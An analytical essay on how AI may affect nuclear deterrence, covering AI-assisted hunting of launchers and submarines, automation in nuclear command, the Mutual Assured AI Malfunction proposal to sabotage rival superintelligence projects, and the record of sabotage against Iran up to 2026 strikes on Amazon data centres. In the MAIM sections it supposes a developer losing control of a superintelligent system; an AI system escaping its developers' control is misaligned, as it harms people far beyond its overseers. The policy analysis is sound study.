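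Underwater drones tracking missile submarines would have to stay quiet, last for months and send their findings through water, which blocks most signals. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that even watching the chokepoints used by British and Chinese submarines would take a very large number of sensors and progress in batteries and miniature electronics as well as AI. Russia and China can keep their submarines near home, where their own sensors help to protect them. Winter-Levy cites a study in which Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

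If the ocean did become transparent, submarines would be severely exposed, because they rely almost entirely on concealment. At 5 knots a submarine covers less than 5 km in half an hour, so it could not escape a barrage the way a truck-mounted missile launcher might. John Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that a system that reliably locates submerged submarines could erode a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate.

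### Whether an attacker could get everything at once

Finding most of a rival's weapons is not enough for a disarming strike. If an attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each of a hundred launchers, the probability of destroying all of them is only about 37%. At 90% each, it is close to zero, and ten launchers would survive on average. A single surviving submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads. The attacker could also use AI to hack the rival's command network and delay the order to retaliate, but testing the malware on the real network would risk discovery.

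How much this matters depends on how much damage an attacker would accept. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think retaliation with even 10% of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would be devastating, but the US government disagrees with them and has long tried to limit the damage it would suffer. Those who favour damage limitation think losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. In their view, AI could change the nuclear balance well before it made a perfect strike possible, because a government that expected to lose fewer cities could threaten escalation more credibly.

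In the 2026 blog post *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale avoids the barrage problem by assuming a surprise attack in peacetime, when Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison and most of their submarines in port. The attacker then has to find only a handful of submarines at sea. Pimpale estimates that leaders need at least 15 minutes to assess an attack and order a reply, and that fast-arriving missiles would land before then. To stop any surviving missiles launched in response, he imagines roughly 100,000 interceptors in orbit, made affordable by AI that does most of the engineering. The United States now has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of a hit by his figures. He estimates that a state with a sufficient lead in AI could build all this in two to five years.

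The plan depends on surprise, but 100,000 interceptors would be hard to hide. Pimpale suggests passing such systems off as civilian satellites, but admits that espionage could expose the deception. A state that feared such an attack could keep more missile trucks on the road and more submarines at sea for far less than the interceptors would cost. Some retaliation might not need an order from the capital. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to fire if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation if its leaders were dead.

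Pimpale accepts that retaliation is usually easier to protect than to prevent, but thinks the side with better AI would adapt faster. Winter-Levy also sees relative speed as critical, because if a state turns progress in AI into military advantage faster than its rivals can respond, their forces will at times be exposed. A sudden leap to superintelligence could make these periods much more dangerous. He expects testing, changes in doctrine and political caution to slow the attacker down. Pimpale's estimate of two to five years leaves little room for such delays, and a single failed component would be enough to leave the attacker open to retaliation.

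Edward Geist of RAND goes further than most doubters, suggesting that AI may turn out to be a "fog of war machine", more useful for deceiving an enemy than for seeing through its deceptions (summarised in Lonergan 2025, *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*). A defender can use a program trained to recognise launchers to find out which decoys fool it. Geist also argues that some tracking problems may be too complex for any computer to solve, although Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. Lonergan expects the effect on deterrence to vary, because military AI includes very different tools whose results depend on who uses them and against whom.

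For now, those who doubt that AI could enable a complete disarming strike have the stronger case, particularly for submarines. Their case is weaker for small arsenals that rely on truck-mounted missiles, because finding a few hundred launchers among decoys is much easier than searching an ocean.

### Confidence and automation

AI could also endanger deterrence through the choices of states that fear their nuclear forces can be found and destroyed. Horowitz, who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, argues that the more a state trusts its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to put AI into its nuclear forces in dangerous ways. A secure state gains little from a faster system that sometimes fails, but a state that fears losing its leaders and missiles in the first minutes of a war may accept an unreliable system in the hope of still being able to retaliate.

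He thinks the risk is highest while a technology is new and its users overrate it. They are then prone to automation bias, trusting a machine over better evidence or their own judgement. In 2003, for example, misplaced confidence in the identification system of American Patriot air defences contributed to attacks on friendly aircraft. An AI system for detecting nuclear attacks would be especially hard to assess because its developers would have to train it on simulations.

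Russia seems to fit the argument that states with less confidence in their nuclear retaliatory forces are more likely to automate them. It has announced Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, and Russian sources have discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. In 2018 President Putin presented Poseidon as part of a response to American missile defences, which suggests some doubt that ordinary missiles would get through. Horowitz points instead to Russia's weaker conventional forces, which may make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. But Russia has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals in the world, and the Soviet Union built Perimeter, its semi-automatic system for nuclear retaliation, when it had far more warheads than Russia has today. The argument fits these facts only if confidence means what leaders believe about their forces, whatever the size of the arsenal. Outsiders often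 infer those beliefs from the same weapons that the argument is supposed to explain.

The United States partly fits Horowitz's argument. The general in charge of its bombers said in 2016 that he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21, and in 2022 the government promised to keep humans involved in every action critical to a decision on nuclear use. Yet Carnegie Corporation of New York's *How Are Modern Technologies Affecting Nuclear Risks?* (2025) reports that AI is already entering American nuclear weapons systems, and the Irregular Warfare Center describes the United States, Russia and China as all adding AI to their nuclear infrastructure "at speed". A secure second strike has therefore not kept AI out of nuclear systems, though this does not refute Horowitz, because a program that sorts satellite images is far less dangerous than one that can launch missiles.

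China is the hardest case for Horowitz's argument. Its arsenal has long been much smaller than the American or Russian one, so it should be more tempted to automate decisions about using nuclear weapons. But in November 2024 Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that humans should control those decisions, and China has responded to its vulnerability in a more traditional way, by building hundreds of new missile silos. Its secret plans may differ from its public position, but the public record suggests that an insecure state with enough money can buy more missiles instead of handing decisions to machines. North Korea and Pakistan, which Horowitz also expects to be tempted, have less money to spend.

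He adds that autocrats may favour automation because they distrust their own officers. Russia and China are both autocracies, so comparing these three powers cannot separate the effect of autocracy from that of insecurity.

### Fear of vulnerability

Fear of losing a retaliatory force could cause instability sooner than an actual loss. Destroying the force would require sensors, software and weapons that work together against an enemy trying to defeat them, but a government may become afraid if it merely believes that its rival may have such a system or soon will. Rivals can count new satellites, but Winter-Levy notes that they may not notice when the United States gets better at analysing data it already collects. A cautious government may therefore prepare for a breakthrough that has not happened.

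Much of the surveillance that makes states fear for their nuclear forces has another purpose. China launched more than 400 satellites in two years, partly to find conventional targets. *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific* (Wermeling 2026) considers whether American conventional missile launchers could survive Chinese surveillance. Radar images used to find such launchers could also show either side's nuclear forces, whatever the satellites' owner intended.

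A state that fears losing its nuclear weapons to an attack can protect them in ways that make war or accidents more likely. It can build more warheads, which is why FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) predicts that better tracking will cause arms races. It can also drive its launchers faster, reduce radio contact with them, or let junior commanders decide when to fire. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI predicts that states will adopt high-risk strategies if advanced AI threatens their ability to retaliate.

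Technology can also ease fears about whether retaliatory forces would survive an attack. Fetter and Sankaran point out that large groups of small satellites would make warning and communication systems harder to destroy, and that better observation could discourage worst-case guesses about a rival's forces. Horowitz adds that faster detection of a launch would give leaders more time to think. These benefits depend on governments trusting the information the systems provide.

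Sending launchers out of their garrisons in a crisis can protect them, but it may also provoke an attack. Destroying a hundred launchers parked at known bases might take a hundred warheads or fewer. Once they scatter, destroying them could take 3,100 at a 20-minute delay. A rival that sees the crews preparing to leave has a short time in which a first strike still looks feasible, and if it strikes then, it does not need to be able to track the launchers after they scatter. The defender knows this, so it has a reason to move its launchers before it is sure that it is in danger.

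## The proposal to deter superintelligence by threatening sabotage

A state that fears for its nuclear forces can hide them better, build more of them, or try to stop its rival from developing the technology that might find and destroy them. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a plan for stopping a rival's development through threats. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed it in March 2025 in the paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They expect states to threaten sabotage against any rival that tries to dominate the others through AI, and they think governments could turn those threats into a fairly stable form of deterrence.

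### The case for MAIM

According to the argument, if only one state had superintelligence, its AI systems could do the work of an enormous staff of scientists and engineers, and might produce missile defences, drones and cyberweapons faster than anyone else could copy or counter them. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the paper, emphasise this speed of invention more than any single weapon. A state with this advantage might no longer have to fear nuclear retaliation. Its rivals could not rely on its promises of good behaviour, so they would see the project as a threat to their survival.

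They would also have reason to fear a project that went wrong. If the developer lost control of a superintelligent system, the damage would not stop at its borders, and even its allies would have grounds to object. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a summary of the proposal, concludes from these two dangers that states "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

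Hendrycks and Khoja think superintelligence projects are easy to sabotage. Training a leading model takes hardware worth billions of dollars, in buildings so large and hot that a developer cannot easily put them underground. Security at most laboratories is lax. A powerful state could block the fragile supply chains for the best chips for months or years. Developers could fix some of these weaknesses, but doing so would slow them down relative to their competitors.

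The saboteur would escalate in steps, starting with espionage and moving to covert sabotage, such as tampering with a model during training. It would then turn to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. *Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that escalating gradually gives the other side a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether a milder measure is enough. The later steps are much more aggressive than the earlier ones. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* observes that most American and Chinese data centres will be on home soil, which protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks.

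The proposed red line is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems develop their successors without human researchers. In a post that Abecassis quotes, Hendrycks described it as thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He expected that it would take months and that rivals could detect and disrupt it.

He chose this line because a recursion could turn a small lead into a large one. If a country is six months ahead of its rival and its AI systems then make research ten times faster, it will gain five years' worth of progress, at the old pace, before the rival reaches the point where the acceleration began. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney begin by questioning this premise. They note that the United States had led China by only about six months, with no sudden jumps, and that China could probably steal a leading American model if it wanted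 to. But rivals can fear a jump without being certain of one. In a later IAPS paper, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney puts the chance that China would expect to be disempowered at about 70%, although he thinks dozens of nuclear warheads would probably survive an attempt to disable a whole arsenal.

The proposal also includes measures to make the threats less dangerous. Governments would explain their escalation ladders in advance, discuss red lines with one another and accept inspections. They would build data centres in remote areas, where an attack would kill fewer people. They would also avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals could no longer stop them. Cold War supporters of arms control objected to missile defences for a similar reason.

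Wildeford and Delaney complain that the paper does not make clear whether it predicts this arrangement or recommends it. Much of the later dispute depends on this distinction, because sabotage might be very likely and still be a poor way to keep the peace.

### Pre-emption in place of retaliation

MAIM takes its name from mutual assured destruction, the usual term for the superpowers' mutual vulnerability in the Cold War. Under nuclear deterrence, a state can own thousands of warheads and suffer no attack as long as it does not fire them, whereas under MAIM a state attacks while its rival is still building its system, before that system has harmed anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja call this pre-emption and compare it with American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

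Strategists usually call action to forestall an imminent attack "pre-emptive" and action against a more distant danger "preventive". Sabotage during a recursion could count as pre-emptive if superintelligence were only weeks away. If a government set its red line earlier to give itself more time, it would be attacking a project that might never have become dangerous.

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work and argue that AI meets none of them in the same way. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these are the wrong standards, because MAIM does not depend on retaliation or on knowing who carried out an attack. This answers the objection for some of the seven conditions, but not for most of them.

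| Condition for nuclear deterrence | Wildeford and Delaney's doubt about AI | Does pre-emption avoid the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | Progress is gradual, with nothing like a missile launch | No |
| A visible attack | Developers can hide projects, and outsiders may misjudge their abilities | No |
| A known attacker | AI could imitate another country's methods | Partly |
| Forces that survive a first strike | Nobody knows what would survive an AI-enabled attack | Yes, if the saboteur acts in time |
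| Retaliation that works | Sabotage may fail, and developers can rebuild | No |
| Weapons that stay under control | Developers may lose control of AI | No, though it gives others a reason to intervene |
| Rules that both sides understand | Governments have not adopted MAIM | No, though talks could help |

The reply on attribution is only partly right. A developer that expects somebody to wreck its training run may hesitate even without knowing who would do it. But Hendrycks and Khoja also intend early sabotage as a warning to a rival that it has crossed a line. The rival cannot take it as a warning if it does not know who was responsible or mistakes the damage for an ordinary fault.

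The more serious difficulty is that the threat of retaliation can deter the saboteur too. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and if Washington expected that, it would not take their threat of sabotage seriously. Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar American warnings to argue that ambiguous threats can work, since no rival has taken down the American power grid. If so, a similar threat might also protect American data centres, and MAIM would be much less able to deter the United States.

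### What a racing state has to lose

In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question whether the threat would deter rivals even if they believed it. They argue, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that halting AI development would leave a state essentially as badly off as a MAIM attack would, because it loses the programme either way. The state might as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails.

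Whether the threat deters depends heavily on how often sabotage succeeds. Suppose, in the same arbitrary units as before, that winning the race is worth 1,000, the programme costs 50, and sabotage has a 90% chance of stopping it. A state that goes ahead has a 10% chance of gaining 1,000, or 100 on average, for an outlay of 50, so it is better off racing. On these figures, the threat deters only if sabotage works more than 95% of the time.

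Abecassis doubts that sabotage could come close to that. Developers monitor training carefully, and if someone corrupts a model, they can return to an earlier saved version. Their hardware may differ from site to site, so a single cyberweapon is unlikely to reach all of it, and they can switch off the power while they look for the cause. He has taken part in tabletop exercises in which the American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other's projects. The attacks slowed development, but he had not yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halt it. He admits that this is a limited sample, and players in a game do not face the consequences of a real war.

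Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. The threat may push a determined rival towards safer methods, or force it to spend money on protection that it would otherwise have spent on research. If the rival still refuses to negotiate or admit inspectors, others will have learned that it is hostile and can "consider sober next steps". These advantages are real, but mostly they would slow the race. The phrase "sober next steps" also doesn't explain the hardest part, which is what to do if sabotage has failed. The remaining options are to accept the outcome or to attack something more valuable. Abecassis warns that the second option would turn deterrence by denial into deterrence by punishment, with a greater risk of uncontrolled escalation.

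Hendrycks and Khoja only touch on a better answer to Rehman and colleagues' objection, which is that a state can give up recursion without giving up AI. It can keep the systems that serve its businesses and the research that people still direct, whereas a state that pursues recursion may lose the data centres that all of this runs on. If an attack in the example would also do 150 worth of damage to the rest of the economy, racing at a 90% risk of sabotage loses 85 on average. Halting would then clearly do the state less harm than being attacked. This works only if the threat of sabotage is narrow enough to leave ordinary AI development alone, and Abecassis doubts that it can be. A model that improves at programming in general will usually improve at AI research too.

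Leaders may not closely follow calculations of average return. Abecassis accepts that a cautious government might abandon a very expensive programme with a high chance of failure even when the average return favours continuing. He also thinks fear of losing the race could make leaders accept risks they would normally refuse.

### How much time a recursion would leave

Abecassis considers a red line at recursion to be about the latest point at which a government could act. He reports that some people think a recursion could plausibly run too quickly for others to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja take his position to be that a recursion would last days to weeks, though his essay gives no figure. They reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave rivals plenty of time to respond.

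Whether a recursion lasting months leaves enough time for sabotage depends on how long the saboteur needs. Escalating gradually is slow because the attacker has to wait after each step to see whether the other side gives way. If a government needs a month to become confident that a recursion has begun, and then waits two weeks after each of three milder attacks, ten weeks will pass before it considers bombing. A recursion lasting a year would leave time for this, but in one lasting two months the government would have to skip most of the milder steps, and the rival would lose the chance to back down. Nobody has observed a recursion, so both sides are relying on forecasts.

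Abecassis, like Wildeford and Delaney, warns of "salami slicing", in which a developer advances in steps too small for any one of them to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not require precise lines. They note that laws use words such as "reasonable" without defining them, and that rivals avoid attacking the American grid without knowing exactly what would provoke retaliation. But a laboratory that automates a little more of its research every month may never produce an event as noticeable as a blackout.

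Hendrycks and Khoja also say that if recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence, inspections could help states enforce earlier lines with a wider margin of safety. This is their better answer on speed, but it concedes much of the argument made by Abecassis, who wants the line drawn at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres, which outsiders can see more easily. Drawing it there would mean losing some benefits of advanced AI, and governments would find it harder to justify attacking a project so far from superintelligence.

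### The false-alarm problem

MAIM requires governments to tell a dangerous project from a harmless one. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) gives four reasons why they may be unable to. First, chips, computing power and data centres are easy to watch but may be poor guides to progress. DeepSeek built its R1 model with much less infrastructure than American companies were using, and credited better algorithms for part of its success. Second, progress may come in bursts that leave no time for analysis. Third, development is spread across many laboratories, including at least a dozen in the United States by Arnold's count. Fourth, watching them takes espionage, which can worsen a crisis because a spy who can measure a rival's progress may also be able to steal its technology.

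Arnold worries about errors in both directions. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and conclude that China was racing for superintelligence. The United States might also miss a new model architecture and do nothing until it was too late.

Because dangerous projects are rare, false alarms make up a larger share of flagged projects than one might expect. Suppose intelligence agencies examine 200 suspected projects, of which 10 (5%) are dangerous. If the agencies flag 80% of the dangerous projects and wrongly flag 10% of the other 190, they flag 8 dangerous projects and 19 others. Only about 30% of the 27 flagged projects are dangerous, and the agencies miss 2 dangerous ones. The first row of the table shows this case, and each of the other rows changes one figure.

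| Projects over the line | Chance of flagging one that is over | Chance of flagging one that is not | Flagged projects that are over the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| 5% | 95% | 10% | 33% |
| 5% | 80% | 2% | 68% |
| 1% | 80% | 10% | 7% |
| 20% | 80% | 10% | 67% |

Catching more of the dangerous projects hardly helps, but clearing more of the harmless ones helps a great deal. This is the strongest argument for the inspections that Hendrycks and Khoja want. The fourth row shows a problem for MAIM. If deterrence works, very few states will pursue dangerous projects, so nearly all the alarms will be false.

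Agencies could wait for a second piece of evidence before acting. If a second check had the same error rates and independent errors, about 77% of the projects flagged by both checks would be over the line. But requiring both checks to agree would miss 36% of the dangerous projects. Errors in intelligence are also often not independent. Two agencies that both start from chip purchases may make the same mistake, and Arnold expects governments to spread false information to hide their progress.

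The stakes that MAIM assumes would give a government reason to attack even with such poor intelligence. Suppose that a rival's superintelligence would do a state 1,000 units of harm, and that open sabotage would bring 100 units of expected harm from retaliation, whether or not the suspicion is correct. If sabotage always worked, it would be worthwhile to attack any project with more than a 10% chance of being over the line. A government that followed this rule would attack all 27 flagged projects and be wrong about 19 of them. If sabotage worked only half the time, the threshold would rise to 20%, and the government would still attack all 27.

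Covert hacking costs less, so it is worthwhile even when a project is less likely to be over the line. At a cost of 10, with sabotage that always works, the threshold falls to 1%. Even the projects that the agencies cleared would then be worth sabotaging, because 2 of those 173, or about 1.2%, are over the line. The result is sensitive to the numbers, and if sabotage worked only half the time, the cleared projects would not be worth attacking. But it suggests that MAIM would be more likely to produce constant low-level sabotage than a tense peace in which nobody attacks. Abecassis saw much the same pattern in his exercises.

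Arnold also describes a spiral in which each side expects to be attacked once it looks close to success, and so attacks first. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the risk of conflict, but reply that any race for superintelligence would have these problems, with or without MAIM. They are right that rejecting the proposal would not make rivals less suspicious. But their reply does not show that MAIM would be stable, because a deterrent has to work under existing conditions, and MAIM's threats make the consequences of each error worse.

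Their case therefore rests on transparency, and Abecassis argues that it is circular. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, the threat of sabotage would persuade rivals to accept inspection. But a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a rival for crossing a line that the state cannot monitor, and it cannot monitor the line without inspection. It could instead threaten something else the rival values until the rival let inspectors in. Abecassis calls this unprecedented and notes that states have reason to resist such blackmail. A voluntary agreement would also solve the problem, but it would require some existing trust.

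### Where the red line would fall in 2026

MAIM's red line separates AI that does research on its own from AI that helps people do it. Measures of companies' progress toward the first depend heavily on what they count. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models had produced more than 80% of the code it merged in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company used a stricter test, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", which rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings.

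OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that can do well-defined tasks, under human direction, that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Neither company describes a recursion, since people still choose or supervise the research.

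There is also evidence that more work remains than these announcements suggest. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reported that more than half of the successful OpenAI agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested AI agents on research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that writing and running code is easier to automate than producing research that experts accept.

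This evidence suggests the line is still ahead, but a rival government would find it hard to tell how far. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months gives it reason to worry, even if the last part of the work proves much harder to automate. Outsiders know these figures only because the companies chose to publish them. Companies now gain customers and investors by claiming rapid progress. If publishing such a figure could provoke a cyberattack, they would have good reason to understate their progress or stop publishing, and foreign agencies would lose one of their few sources of information.

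### From proposal to planning

American analysts have begun to discuss intervention as a practical matter. *Superpowers and AGI*, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) on 27 August 2026, considers how the United States and China might behave as artificial general intelligence (AGI) approaches. It defines AGI as AI that can match people on a wide variety of tasks, a lower standard than superintelligence. The report divides the future into four phases: both states pursue AGI, one is about to reach it, one has it, and both have it. It warns that these phases may blur together if the arrival of AGI is neither distinct nor observable, a point close to Arnold's objection.

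CNAS recommends that Washington hold an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene against a Chinese AGI project. It also recommends better tracking of progress, diplomatic channels with China, and preparations to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first. But CNAS disputes MAIM's premise that AGI would automatically bring geopolitical dominance. It argues that a state would still have to turn AGI into wealth and military power, and might fail. If that is right, a state loses less by coming second, and the case for a dangerous attack is weaker.

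Press coverage focused on the report's options for force. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes Jacob Stokes, the report's lead author and a former Obama administration official, as writing that cyberattacks on AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He calls missiles and bombs "the final option", with the greatest risk of escalation. The recommendation CNAS lists is to hold an exercise, though TechRadar's headline reads like advice to bomb China. According to Dir.bg's *Съветник на Обама*, a Bulgarian news report, Stokes thinks states already accept cyberattacks to some extent as a practice below the threshold of war, while bombing would cross a line that the United States and China have never crossed. The same distinction separates the lower and upper steps of the MAIM ladder.

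Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures* reports that Stokes also wants Washington to assess what intelligence would justify increasingly aggressive measures. The false-alarm figures suggest how difficult that would be. Agencies with the error rates in the example could rarely give a president 90% confidence before a missile strike, and strikes ordered at 30% confidence would usually hit the wrong data centre.

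Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could be considered an act of war, and they predict that governments will become more willing to accept sabotage as self-defence once they understand the danger. They point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. The Chinese response also casts doubt on this prediction. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in the state-run Global Times, describes talk of armed attacks on civilian infrastructure as "indistinguishable from terrorism". An editorial is not a statement of military policy, and opinion in Beijing could change. For now, though, if American bombs destroyed a Chinese data centre, the Chinese government would be unlikely to regard the attack as part of an agreed escalation ladder.

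Two of the RAND critics have since worked on alternatives. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours mutual restraint and assurance. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry more resilient, so that an attack on it would achieve less. This follows the Cold War logic of protecting missiles so that neither side gains by firing first. It conflicts with MAIM, which depends on AI projects remaining easy to damage. Hendrycks and Khoja think a rival that hardens its project and also refuses to negotiate has confirmed that it is hostile, because nobody else can stop a project that can survive sabotage.

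## Sabotage and air strikes around Iran, 2010 to 2026

Hendrycks and Khoja compare their proposed sabotage of AI projects with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Foreign states have attacked that programme for more than fifteen years, first with malware and assassins and later with bombers, so there is an unusually long record of what such attacks achieve. In 2026 Iran attacked Amazon data centres in the Gulf. According to Kahn's *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026), these were apparently the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in any conflict.

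### Stuxnet

Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin uranium gas to separate the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to less than 5% and a bomb needs about 90%, but the same machines can produce both.

Security researchers discovered the computer worm Stuxnet in June 2010. The control systems at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant had no internet connection, so the worm probably arrived on USB sticks. It took over the controllers that set the centrifuges' speed, ran the machines too fast and then too slow, and sent normal readings to the operators. Engineers saw centrifuges break but did not know why. Neither the United States nor Israel has admitted responsibility, but David Sanger of the New York Times reported in 2012 that they had built the worm together.

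The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz around the start of 2010. Fewer than half of the installed machines were enriching uranium at the time, so Iran had many to spare. Cameras belonging to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors, recorded workers removing broken machines and installing new ones almost as quickly. Natanz produced more enriched uranium in 2010 than in 2009.

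Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran vary widely. Sanger reported that officials in the Obama administration put the delay at 18 months to two years, though others in the government doubted this. In the RUSI Journal in 2013, Ivanka Barzashka found the evidence of damage inconclusive and thought the worm might even have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses in its plant. The dispute is hard to settle because the answer depends on how fast Iran would have expanded without Stuxnet. Iran lost 11% of the machines and replaced them within months, which is more consistent with a short delay than a two-year one, unless the breakages also made its engineers wary of adding more.

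Stuxnet did not deter Iran, which had about 19,000 centrifuges by 2013. Iran also built up its own force of hackers. American officials blamed Iran for an attack in August 2012 that wiped some 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, and for flooding the websites of American banks with traffic. The dispute between governments was therefore already harming companies.

### Assassinations and explosions

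Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers killed four Iranian scientists with links to the nuclear programme. A fifth, Fereydoon Abbasi, survived a car bomb and soon became head of Iran's atomic energy organisation. Iran blamed Israel for the killings. Their deaths may have deprived Iran of expertise, but it kept adding centrifuges throughout.

The largest reduction in Iran's nuclear program came from a negotiated agreement in 2015. In return for sanctions relief, Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, limited enrichment to 3.67% and admitted more inspectors. Sabotage may have helped persuade Iran to negotiate, but sanctions were hurting its economy far more. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year.

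A second wave of sabotage began in July 2020, when an explosion wrecked a centrifuge assembly hall at Natanz. Iran said it would build a replacement inside a nearby mountain. In November a remotely operated gun killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western governments considered the founder of Iran's past nuclear weapons work. Within days Iran's parliament passed a law requiring enrichment to 20% and threatening to restrict inspections.

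In April 2021 saboteurs cut the power at Natanz and damaged many centrifuges underground. Intelligence officials told the New York Times that recovery could take at least nine months. Within a week Iran began enriching uranium to 60%, which President Hassan Rouhani presented as his answer to the sabotage. Enriching uranium to 60% takes nearly all the work needed to reach 90%. Two months after the sabotage, a drone attack targeted a workshop that made centrifuge parts, and Iran eventually moved that work underground at Natanz.

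The damage delayed parts of the programme, but Iran responded each time by advancing the programme further or building deeper underground. It would probably have buried some plants anyway. Iran started work on the Fordow enrichment plant, under about 80 metres of rock, before anyone discovered Stuxnet. It also had good reason to fear air strikes because Israel had bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Iran linked its move to 60% enrichment much more directly to sabotage.

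### The bombing of 2025 and the war of 2026

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing that day and they never got there, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Israel attacked nuclear sites and air defences, and killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. On 22 June American bombers dropped fourteen bombs of more than 13 tonnes each on Fordow and Natanz, while a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. Iran fired missiles at Israeli cities throughout the twelve-day war, and at an American air base in Qatar after giving warning.

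The bombing did far more damage than the sabotage had. CNA reports that it destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except the newly declared one at Isfahan, whose condition is unknown. American officials estimated that it delayed Iran's nuclear program by around two years, while a leaked assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency put the delay at a few months. Any estimate depends partly on whether it measures the time Iran would need to rebuild its plants or the time it would need to make a weapon from the uranium it already had.

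Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% before the attack, according to IAEA estimates reported by the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. That is enough for about ten bombs by the agency's standard, if Iran enriches it further. Inspectors had been visiting Iranian sites almost daily. Iran has since kept them out of every site bombed in June 2025, and they have seen only the Bushehr power station. In November 2026 the IAEA still could not say where the stockpile was, whether Iran had diverted any of it, or exactly where the Isfahan plant was.

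The bombing therefore delayed the programme and hid what was left of it. It is difficult to judge whether it also deterred Iran from building a bomb, because American intelligence agencies had concluded before the war that Iran was not building one. The attack may also have given more influence to Iranians who want a bomb.

On 28 February 2026, eight months after the first campaign, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, President Trump has repeatedly described the aim as preventing an Iranian nuclear weapon, and the fighting damaged nuclear sites again. A ceasefire broke down in July. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) reports that the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September. By mid-November, no talks on limiting Iran's nuclear work had begun.

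### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to businesses and governments. It groups its data centres into regions and divides each region into at least three availability zones, each with its own buildings. When one zone fails, the others take over its work. The zones in a region are within 100 km of one another, according to WTOP News' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026).

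On the afternoon of 1 March, Gulf time, something hit a data centre in one of AWS's three UAE zones. AWS (2026) first reported a "localized power issue", then said that "objects" had struck the building and started a fire. Firefighters cut off the mains supply and the generators. About 17 hours after the first impact, a second UAE zone lost power, and a zone in Bahrain failed at almost the same time.

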